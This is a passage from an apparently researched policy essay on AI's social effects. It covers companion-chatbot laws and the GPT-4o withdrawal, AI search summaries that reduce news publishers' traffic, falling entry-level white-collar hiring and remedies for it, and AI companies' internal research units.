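Even so, the law had wide support. OpenAI backed it, and the state Senate passed an earlier version by 39 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is simpler and covers adults as well as minors. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Padilla says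 California is regulating where the federal government has not, although the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies under older consumer-protection law.

None of these laws requires operators to measure loneliness. A rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved, or that more people are using the product. Regulators would learn more if large operators had to run trials of their time limits and publish the effects on users' sleep, friendships and time on other services.

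### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A company can also hurt attached users by taking a product away. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is several hundred thousand people for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

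Nobody seems to have measured how many GPT-4o users were seriously distressed, but the British trial makes their reaction easier to believe. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. When offered the chance to say goodbye to the AI, 44% accepted, even though it took extra time. They had talked to the model for only a month, in short sessions, whereas some GPT-4o users had talked to theirs for more than a year.

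Replacing a model that has a history of flattery, such as GPT-4o, may be good for future users but painful for existing ones. A company can make the loss easier by announcing the replacement date well in advance and letting people keep their conversations. It should take the same care when it excludes minors, as Character.AI partly did by first reducing the hours they could spend chatting.

### When a companion is the only support

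Restricting AI companions may remove support from people who have no other. In the experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026), talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that the other person was a stranger and that companions did better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. It also cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. A teenager who cannot confide in family may be better off talking to a chatbot late at night than having no support.

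The usual reply is that the relief does not last. The experiments that found relief lasted up to about a week, whereas four weeks with a warm model in the British trial did not detectably improve emotional or social health. The same review describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen student or other peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from companions have lower wellbeing. This finding only weakly justifies restrictions, because people who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek such support.

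The objection is strongest against outright bans and sudden withdrawals. It is weak against rules that stop companions from flattering users or discouraging them from taking breaks, because the support stays in place. A two-hour daily limit also still allows a long conversation on a bad night. But isolated teenagers do lack other support. In Gallup's survey, young people with no friendships of any kind were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family. A teacher, youth worker or counsellor could be that adult, but somebody has to pay for their time, and California's legislature attached no funding to either law.

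## AI answers and the visits that news publishers lose

An AI answer on a search page can take visits away from the website that supplied the facts. Suppose a local reporter spends three days finding out why the town's swimming pool has closed. Someone searches for the reason, and Google's AI summary gives it correctly in two sentences. The reader doesn't need to open the article, so the newspaper that paid for the reporting earns nothing from the search. A more accurate model would give readers even less reason to visit.

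Google has two products of this kind. AI Overviews are summaries that usually appear above the ordinary links. Google launched them for American users in May 2024. AI Mode is a version of search that works like a chatbot.

### Content in exchange for visits

For about two decades, publishers let search engines copy their pages for free because the search engines sent them readers, who saw advertisements and sometimes subscribed. No contract required this exchange, but it worked because a results page showed only a headline and a line or two of text, so anyone who wanted more had to click.

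Suppose a newspaper gets a million visits a month from Google and earns 4 cents from each, half from advertising and half from subscriptions that begin with such a visit. That comes to $40,000. Now suppose 40% of those visits come from searches that start to show an AI summary, and that the summary cuts clicks by 38%:

monthly loss = 1,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.38 × $0.04 = $6,080

Reporting costs the same however many people read it. If the newspaper spends $38,000 a month, losing 15% of its search visits turns a $2,000 profit into a $4,080 loss. The newspaper is invented, but *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports percentages close to the two used here, measured among American users.

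### How much the summaries reduce clicks

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 68,879 Google searches these adults made, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

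When Pew first published these findings in July 2025, Google called the method flawed and the queries unrepresentative. The next month Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks to websites were roughly stable and that their quality had improved, but she gave no figures.

The Pew comparison cannot fully separate the effect of summaries from the kinds of searches that produce them. Google tends to show summaries for questions, and someone who asks how tall a mountain is may never have meant to open a website. The difference persisted after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of queries, but they could not fully account for what people intended. They also collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

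Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw the summaries. In early 2026, they gave 770 Americans a browser extension, which hid AI Overviews for about half of them and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches where Google produced a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who could not. The two groups behaved alike on other searches. People who saw summaries did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more often.

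Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, which implies a loss of roughly 15% of clicks across all searches. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer, and the study counted visits to every kind of website, so the loss for news could be larger or smaller. In an August update for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen also compared how long visitors stayed and how often they left immediately, and found no difference between the groups. This is evidence against Google's claim about quality.

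Wikipedia's records show how easily a publisher could blame AI for too much of its lost traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, because Google had not yet made AI Overviews a standard part of search in Germany. Average monthly visits from search engines changed as follows.

| | Before May 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
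|---|---|---|---|
| English article | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German article | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to the German articles fell too, so something other than AI Overviews must explain much of the English decline. Dividing the English ratio by the German (0.843 ÷ 0.892) leaves a fall of about 5.5%, and a comparison with French gave 4.8%. Looking only at English visits before and after would have overstated the effect nearly threefold. The effect on searches that showed a summary was probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches there.

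Publishers' own figures are more alarming but have no such comparison. Google traffic to publishers worldwide fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to Press Gazette and Chartbeat data cited by The Keyword. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by 89% in the worst case, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but about two of those three years came before AI Overviews. Changes to Google's ranking and readers' move to video or chatbots may explain part of these losses.

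### Blocking crawlers and charging them

A publisher can use a public file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. Google's search crawler generally obeys. However, heise's *EU opens proceedings against Google* explains that it collects pages for both ordinary results and AI summaries, so a publisher that blocks it also disappears from search. A separate setting, Google-Extended, keeps pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models but not out of the summaries. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* says that its controls on preview text also apply to AI Overviews. But removing preview text also makes a publisher's ordinary listing less attractive.

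Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, can enforce a publisher's refusal to be crawled. In July 2025 it began blocking known AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and started testing pay-per-crawl, in which a site sets a price per page and a crawler either pays or gets an error message stating the price. This works against companies whose crawlers serve only AI products and identify themselves honestly. It does not solve the problem with Google, because few publishers can block Google's crawler without losing readers they need.

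The price would not have to be high. In mid-2025, Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent, according to Cloudflare data (*Towards an Agent-First Web*, 2026). At that rate, Google would crawl nearly 12 million pages a month from the newspaper in the example, and about a twentieth of a cent per page would replace the lost $6,080. Google would presumably crawl less if it had to pay.

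### Licensing deals and the publishers left out

Some AI companies pay for news. OpenAI has signed deals with individual publishers, including a 2024 agreement with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Microsoft has a programme that pays publishers who contribute to the answers of its Copilot assistant, and Google has been testing payments.

A small newspaper has little bargaining power, because an AI company can do without any one local title. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could therefore concentrate money and visibility among already powerful publishers. A licence also replaces advertising income more easily than it replaces subscribers, and in the example, half the newspaper's income depends on readers coming to the site and deciding to stay.

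Signing a deal can also weaken a publisher's position in the next negotiation. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that new agreements with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing. Publishers that sign them can no longer threaten to opt out, which is their main source of bargaining power.

### Britain's rules for Google

A competition authority can force Google to separate search from AI summaries, which no publisher can do. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search. This lets the regulator set rules for Google without first proving that it broke the law. The CMA imposed the first of these rules, the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), on 3 June.

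| What Google must do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let sites keep their content out of AI features in search | Google made a control available worldwide on 31 August |
| Show publishers how many clicks AI features send them | Google began adding the data on 1 December, two days before the deadline |
| Offer the same choice for single pages | Due by 3 March 2027 |
| Not demote sites that opt out in ordinary results | Google says it does not use the choice as a ranking signal |
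| Credit sources accurately, with clear links | Google has until March 2027 to complete all changes |

The rule covers what British users see, but publishers everywhere can opt out. Few seem eager to do so. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out to measure what it would lose, though its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks as a result. The opt-out covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has begun placing its Top Stories, a row of current news articles, inside AI Overviews, so a publisher that opts out may lose that spot too.

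The larger difficulty is that if one publisher opts out of AI summaries, Google can still write them from other sites. The publisher then loses its link in the summary and still loses clicks to it. If most newspapers opted out together, the summaries would get worse and Google would have a reason to pay them. But each newspaper does better by staying in while the others opt out, and an agreement to opt out together could break competition law.

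Many publishers were waiting for click data before trying Google's AI opt-out. "Everyone is holding off," the chief executive of one British publisher said in Abu-Fadel's *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (2026). Google now says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, did not see this on most of the sites he checked, though he says they are not a fair sample. The data cannot settle whether AI summaries reduce visits, because it leaves out readers who would have clicked if there had been no summary.

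Publishers had asked the CMA for separate choices for each AI feature, but the regulator thought this would make the controls too complicated. Some wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, but the CMA judged that this would cost much more than better controls, since even a small cost per site adds up across the whole web. Google had objected to controls for single pages, saying they would require constant re-crawling, but the CMA said it had seen no evidence for that.

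The CMA put off the question of fair payment, saying it would bring forward further measures if needed. This is the most important gap, because a right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that cannot afford to use it. The CMA could also look at where summaries appear. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a summary at the top of the page cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while one lower down made no measurable difference. Google may place summaries lower for different kinds of question, which could explain this result, so the effect of position would need a separate test. Google could easily run one, and the CMA could ask for the results.

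### The European case and payment laws

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment or a real chance to refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, also raised the concern that rival AI developers were possibly put at a disadvantage, DW reported. Google replied that the complaint behind the case could stifle innovation. The European Publishers Council filed its own complaint in February 2026.

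The worldwide opt-out partly addresses the concern about refusal but not the one about payment. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing its investigation, and a small publisher may not survive a long one. The British system can work faster because it sets rules for future conduct without having to prove a past offence.

Other governments have tried to make platforms pay for news directly. Australia's 2021 bargaining code lets the government designate a platform, which must then negotiate with publishers. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses between their final offers. Google and Meta signed deals to avoid designation, but Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. A platform can also avoid such a law by removing news, as Meta did in Canada in 2023.

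In December 2024, Australia proposed charging large search and social media companies whether or not they carry news. They could reduce the charge by paying publishers. This would remove the incentive to drop news, but the charge as first outlined would not apply to a company that offers only a chatbot.

### Does anyone owe publishers visits?

Google and its defenders can reasonably say that search exists to serve readers, not publishers. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, and newspapers themselves repeat facts that others discovered. Many newspapers also publish pages that give a match's start time, mainly to attract visits from search. If an AI summary replaces visits to those pages, readers save time and society loses little.

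The evidence that AI Overviews help readers is weak. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment found searching just as easy, and the results just as good, when the extension hid the summaries. A survey may miss a few seconds saved on each search, but it should have picked up a large benefit. AI answers on a publisher's own website can help readers without taking visits from the publisher, because those readers are already on the site. The Washington Post tested such answers with 37,561 readers, and *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers spread readers' attention more widely across the news.

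The case for protecting original reporting is much stronger than the case for protecting visits. Once a reporter finds out why the town pool closed, everyone in town can benefit, including people who never pay for the news. Economists call such information a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it. AI answers make the shortage worse because they spread the facts further while the newspaper earns less from them. If the newspaper closes, there may be nobody to investigate the next closure, and AI systems would then have no report to summarise. No single AI company has much reason to prevent this, because its competitors would also benefit from the reporting it paid for.

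Paying publishers therefore makes more sense than trying to restore every lost click. But paying for each page crawled or cited would reward them for producing more pages, which they could do with AI, much as streaming royalties reward people who upload songs in bulk. Canada offers a better model. Google pays C$100 million a year to news organisations there, and most of them receive a share based on how many journalists they employ. This requires someone to decide who counts as a journalist, and it should not be Google or a government that the journalists report on.

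## Fewer entry-level and white-collar jobs

A company can hire fewer people because of AI without dismissing anyone. Suppose an accountancy firm used to hire ten graduates a year to check invoices and draft routine reports. An AI system now does most of this work accurately, so the firm hires six. Its existing staff keep their jobs, its clients pay a little less, and four graduates work elsewhere or keep looking, without ever learning that the firm would once have hired them. As with AI summaries of the news, the loss grows as the model becomes more accurate.

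No one has clearly done anything wrong. The AI company sold a tool that works. The firm has no duty to hire ten people, and if it did, a competitor that hired six could charge less. A product rule that stopped the tool from checking invoices would also take that help away from small businesses that could never afford an accountant.

A firm that hires fewer graduates harms others, because the graduates who check invoices become the experienced accountants the whole profession later needs. But a firm that trains graduates may lose them to a competitor, so each firm would rather the others did the training. Trainees used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing routine work. If AI does that work, training costs a firm more. Governments can use taxes, public spending and law to change the incentives for every firm at once, which an AI company cannot do by retraining its model.

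### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training, published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued, as Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). Extending that trend to the present gives about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million.

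The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would in any case have grown a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019, the gap would be about 0.9 million. The comparison also counts every departure from the earlier trend as a loss, whatever caused it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

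Two of the researchers' other figures do not depend on the line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the wider economy, that share was almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This matters for policy because most help for workers starts when somebody loses a job.

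### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in the records of the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by "AI exposure", an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up the tasks in each job.

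Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the study's main result:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but the rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs did not rise. Base pay hardly changed.

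Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. They tested several other explanations using a slightly different measure, which compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. Without adjustment, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points on that measure.

| Other explanation | How the study tested it | Gap that remained |
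|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, which rose from March 2022 | Adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to rates | 18 points |
| Over-hiring by technology companies | Left out computer occupations, then technology firms | About the same, or slightly smaller |
| A 2022 tax change that made software development dearer | The same two exclusions | About the same, or slightly smaller |
| Remote work, which can make juniors harder to train | Adjusted for how much of the work people can do from home | 15 to 17 points |
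| Changes affecting educated workers | Adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points |

The interest-rate test may miss how higher rates affected office jobs, because its measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after rates rose but before ChatGPT existed. However, the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

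The tax explanation also doesn't fit the dates well. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for software development over five years instead of taking it all in the first year. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, yet the gap grew over the following year. Hiring may respond slowly, but one would expect the gap at least to stop growing.

Education is the hardest explanation to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the estimate. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

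Part of the decline also reversed a pandemic boom. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, leaving them roughly 17 points below where they started.

The size of the gap outside ADP's customers is uncertain too. The sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey, where it was not clearly different from zero.

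### Studies that find little effect

Broader measures show less effect on jobs. According to SIEPR, unemployment among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. An October 2025 Yale Budget Lab study found that the mix of occupations in the US was changing only a little faster than in the early years of the internet. But a measure of the whole economy can easily miss a change confined to people in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

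The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records of pay and hours. This let them compare chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. Another version of the work, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the result holds for early-career jobs. Early-career employment did fall in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that adopted AI did not drive the fall.

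This evidence seriously weakens the view that the American gap is simply AI replacing workers, but it doesn't settle the matter. The records end in December 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since. Comparing firms can also miss effects that spread between them. If an accountancy firm that uses AI wins clients from one that doesn't, the firm without AI may be the one that stops hiring.

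*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses more recent data, from June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work and unemployment among them is highest. Unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true when Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching.

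Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, concluded that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs. SIEPR reached a different conclusion, and the two may disagree partly because researchers measure exposure in different ways.

Some of the remaining conflict between payroll and unemployment data is only apparent, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop is missing from a software company's payroll yet does not count as unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in jobs less exposed to AI offset most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The graduate working in a shop may still earn less for years and never get the experience a better job requires.

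Pay could fall instead of employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment company Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report 6.7% lower real wage growth in exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment, nearly the reverse of the ADP result. The loss was largest among service workers and absent among top earners, which is odd because AI mainly does office work. Low-paid workers had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, and the end of those rises might explain part of the result.

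AI's effect on jobs should appear early in call centres, since chatbots now answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. But the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.9 million people, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to trade association figures cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, so some of it may be work that moved abroad.

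Employers in the United States seem to be hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, though the effect on total employment is small. A plausible explanation is that interest rates and earlier over-hiring started the decline and AI has prolonged it, but nobody has precisely measured AI's share of the decline. Remedies that do not require proof of the cause are therefore preferable, since a graduate without a first job needs much the same help whichever explanation is right.

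### Reporting job losses caused by AI

Several proposals start with collecting better information. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. Companies would also have to report positions they left unfilled because of AI, and the evidence points more to reduced hiring than to layoffs.

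It is hard to track AI's effect on jobs through employer reports because employers would have to state their own motives. American law already requires most large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and in 2025 New York added a box to its notice form asking whether automation was a reason. No employer ticked it in the first months. Yet companies often blame AI for layoffs when talking to investors. SIEPR reports that some economists and industry leaders doubt these claims, because some companies seem to be freeing up money for AI investment or shedding staff they hired during the pandemic. Managers may also not know whether a weak market or a useful new tool led them to hire fewer people.

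In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) work with the state's employment department to track job losses through unemployment insurance claims, without having to establish why employers cut jobs. These claims cover people who have been laid off, but new graduates usually can't claim because they haven't yet earned enough.

A better rule might only require employers to add each worker's job title to the pay reports they already send their state every quarter for unemployment insurance. Most states do not collect job titles now. With them, officials could count how many people in their early twenties start work in each occupation, and employers would not have to explain their staffing decisions.

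### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining is the most popular proposal, and the evidence for it is mixed. The United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Benjamin Hyman compared applicants who happened to get lenient investigators with those who got strict ones. Accepted workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but the yearly gain had almost disappeared by the end. A randomised evaluation of the main federal training scheme in 28 local areas found that access to funded training did not raise earnings within 30 months, whereas personal help from employment staff did. Many people in the comparison groups found training elsewhere, which would hide some of the benefit of training.

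Programmes that train people for particular jobs have done better. Year Up gives Americans aged 18 to 24 about six months of training in fields such as computing and finance, then a six-month internship. In a randomised trial, it raised earnings by roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year, and the gain lasted at least until the seventh year. The programme cost about $28,000 a person, and the companies that took the interns paid more than half. It is the most relevant success for people who have never had an office job, but AI could undermine it because it relies on companies wanting juniors to do routine office work.

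Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a worker over 50 who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 could receive half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, a gain of 26%. The scheme appeared to pay for itself through taxes and lower benefit payments. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s offered displaced workers a more generous supplement but had only a small effect on employment.

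That American result makes wage insurance attractive for experienced office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Wage insurance would not help the four graduates in the example, who have no previous wage to insure. The trade programme also required officials to investigate whether foreign competition had caused each group's job losses, and establishing that AI had caused them would be harder still. The programme's authorisation lapsed in July 2022, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers. A replacement could cover any displaced worker, so officials would not have to investigate the cause.

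RAISE US, which co-published the 1.5 million estimate, is testing new kinds of training and incentives. It started in June 2026 with more than $500 million and state partners in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, as Boak reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). At Year Up's cost per person, that money would train about 18,000 people. Spread over 1.5 million missing jobs, it would be about $330 per job. The pilots can show what works, but only governments could pay for it nationally.

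States control many occupational licences, and they could lower some barriers to new work at relatively little cost by recognising relevant experience or accepting each other's licences. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey projection, estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move into growing work with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These are a consultancy's estimates and depend on how fast firms automate, but states could change their licensing rules without waiting to see whether the forecast is right.

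### Shorter hours, taxes and public funds

Shorter hours would in principle spread the remaining work among more people. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 to cut the standard American working week from 40 hours to 32 without loss of pay. This would raise the cost of an hour's work by 25%, making AI systems more attractive to employers. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer studied France's reduction of its standard week from 39 hours to 35 by comparing most of the country with Alsace-Moselle, where local holiday rules had weakened the reform. They found no gain in employment. People may still want shorter hours for the free time.

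Taxes on labour can make AI cheaper for an employer than a person, even when the AI costs more than the person's salary. Suppose a graduate earns $60,000. An American employer also pays 7.65% in payroll tax, or $4,590, so an AI service that does the same work for $62,000 saves the employer $2,590. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%.

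A tax on AI would narrow this difference, and in October 2025 Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. A tax only on AI that replaces workers would rely on the same unreliable statements of motive as the layoff reports, while a tax on all AI would also apply to clinics that use it to read scans faster. Cutting payroll tax for the first two years of a person's first full-time job looks better targeted. It would lower the cost of hiring trainees regardless of why demand for them had fallen, though the government would also subsidize many hires that firms would have made anyway.

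Britain charges large employers a levy of 0.5% of their wage bill, which they can recover by spending it on approved training. Large firms that leave training to their competitors therefore still have to pay. But after the levy began in 2017, the number of new apprentices fell, and employers spent much of the money on older staff they already had. A levy meant to protect entry-level jobs would have to reserve money for new entrants.

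A public fund could own shares in AI companies, or in companies generally, and pay the returns to everyone. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The main obstacle is scale, because a $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each American only about $120 a year. Federal law now promises $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, which may help those children as adults but won't help this year's graduates. A fund could share very large AI profits if they arrive, but until then it would be a poor substitute for a salary.

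Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to employ people in care, education and public services. These jobs would be open to people no company has ever hired, and would raise pay elsewhere by tightening the labour market. They would not train people for professions such as accountancy, so professional training would need separate support.

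### What AI companies can contribute

AI companies have data that governments lack. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to a standard American list of work tasks to estimate how much people use Claude for each occupation's work. It also classifies this use as "automative", where Claude does the task, or "augmentative", where Claude helps a person do it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' most direct evidence on AI's role draws on this distinction. Where automative use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less, and the association weakened steadily with age. Augmentative use showed no such pattern among young workers and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Results were similar with later releases of the Index. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce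 this difference between the two kinds of use.

The Index covers only one company's products, and the people who use Claude are not typical of all workers. Claude also classifies the conversations. More importantly, a conversation does not show what happened at the workplace. An accountant who hands Claude a whole report may go home early, take on another client or hire one fewer graduate, and all three look the same in the data. The company's own economists also decide what to publish, which raises questions about the Index's independence.

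The Danish study suggests how to fill the gap. AI companies could give a national statistics office their records of which businesses buy their services and how heavily each one uses them. The office could link those records to payrolls under its usual confidentiality rules and see whether heavy users hire fewer young people. That would be far more informative than asking employers whether AI was the reason.

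Companies can also give money. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, which has its own jobs programme, are among the partners of RAISE US. Donations are useful for pilots, but donors can stop giving at any time, and it seems unwise to let the sellers of AI decide how much help displaced workers get.

The most ambitious suggestion is for AI companies to build products that assist workers instead of replacing them. Some evidence suggests that assistance helps beginners most. SIEPR describes a call-centre study in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by about 30% among the least experienced agents. The Danish workers mostly spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones.

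AI that assists agents can still reduce hiring. If each agent handles 15% more calls and the number of calls stays the same, a centre with 100 agents needs only 87. It will keep all 100 only if customers call more or the company has other useful work for them. Whether the product protects or removes jobs therefore depends partly on whether the business is growing, which the product's designer doesn't control.

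Competition makes it harder for a firm to keep its graduate jobs. Suppose the accountancy firm could replace the routine work of each $60,000 graduate with a $10,000 AI service. If it keeps all four graduates, it spends $200,000 a year more than a competitor that uses the AI service instead, which is 5% of costs for a firm that spends $4 million. Some clients might pay the difference, especially if graduates working with AI catch mistakes that AI alone would miss, but others would leave. An AI company that refused to sell the cheaper service would lose the business to another supplier, and firms can already use a general model to draft reports, whether to help a graduate or to replace one.

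Firms are likely to keep using AI to assist staff, rather than replace them, where that is more profitable or where buyers or the law require it. For example, a government could require every firm bidding for audits of public bodies to train a certain number of juniors. All bidders would then face the same cost, so none could undercut the others by dropping its trainees. Taxpayers would pay somewhat more for each audit.

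## Where the work sits inside AI companies

Several AI companies employ people to study the social effects of their products, and some also fund outsiders working on those effects. Suppose an economist at an AI company suspects that the firms using its model most heavily are hiring fewer graduates. The economist needs customer records to check this and the company's permission to publish the result. Confirming the suspicion helps graduates only if somebody then changes the product or pays for help, such as training.

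Anthropic has put most of this research in an internal unit. OpenAI divides the work between its own teams and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 from three research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks effects on jobs and the economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder, leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic gave no staff number at the launch, but in late 2025 The Verge had counted nine people in Societal Impacts, out of more than 2,000 at the company.

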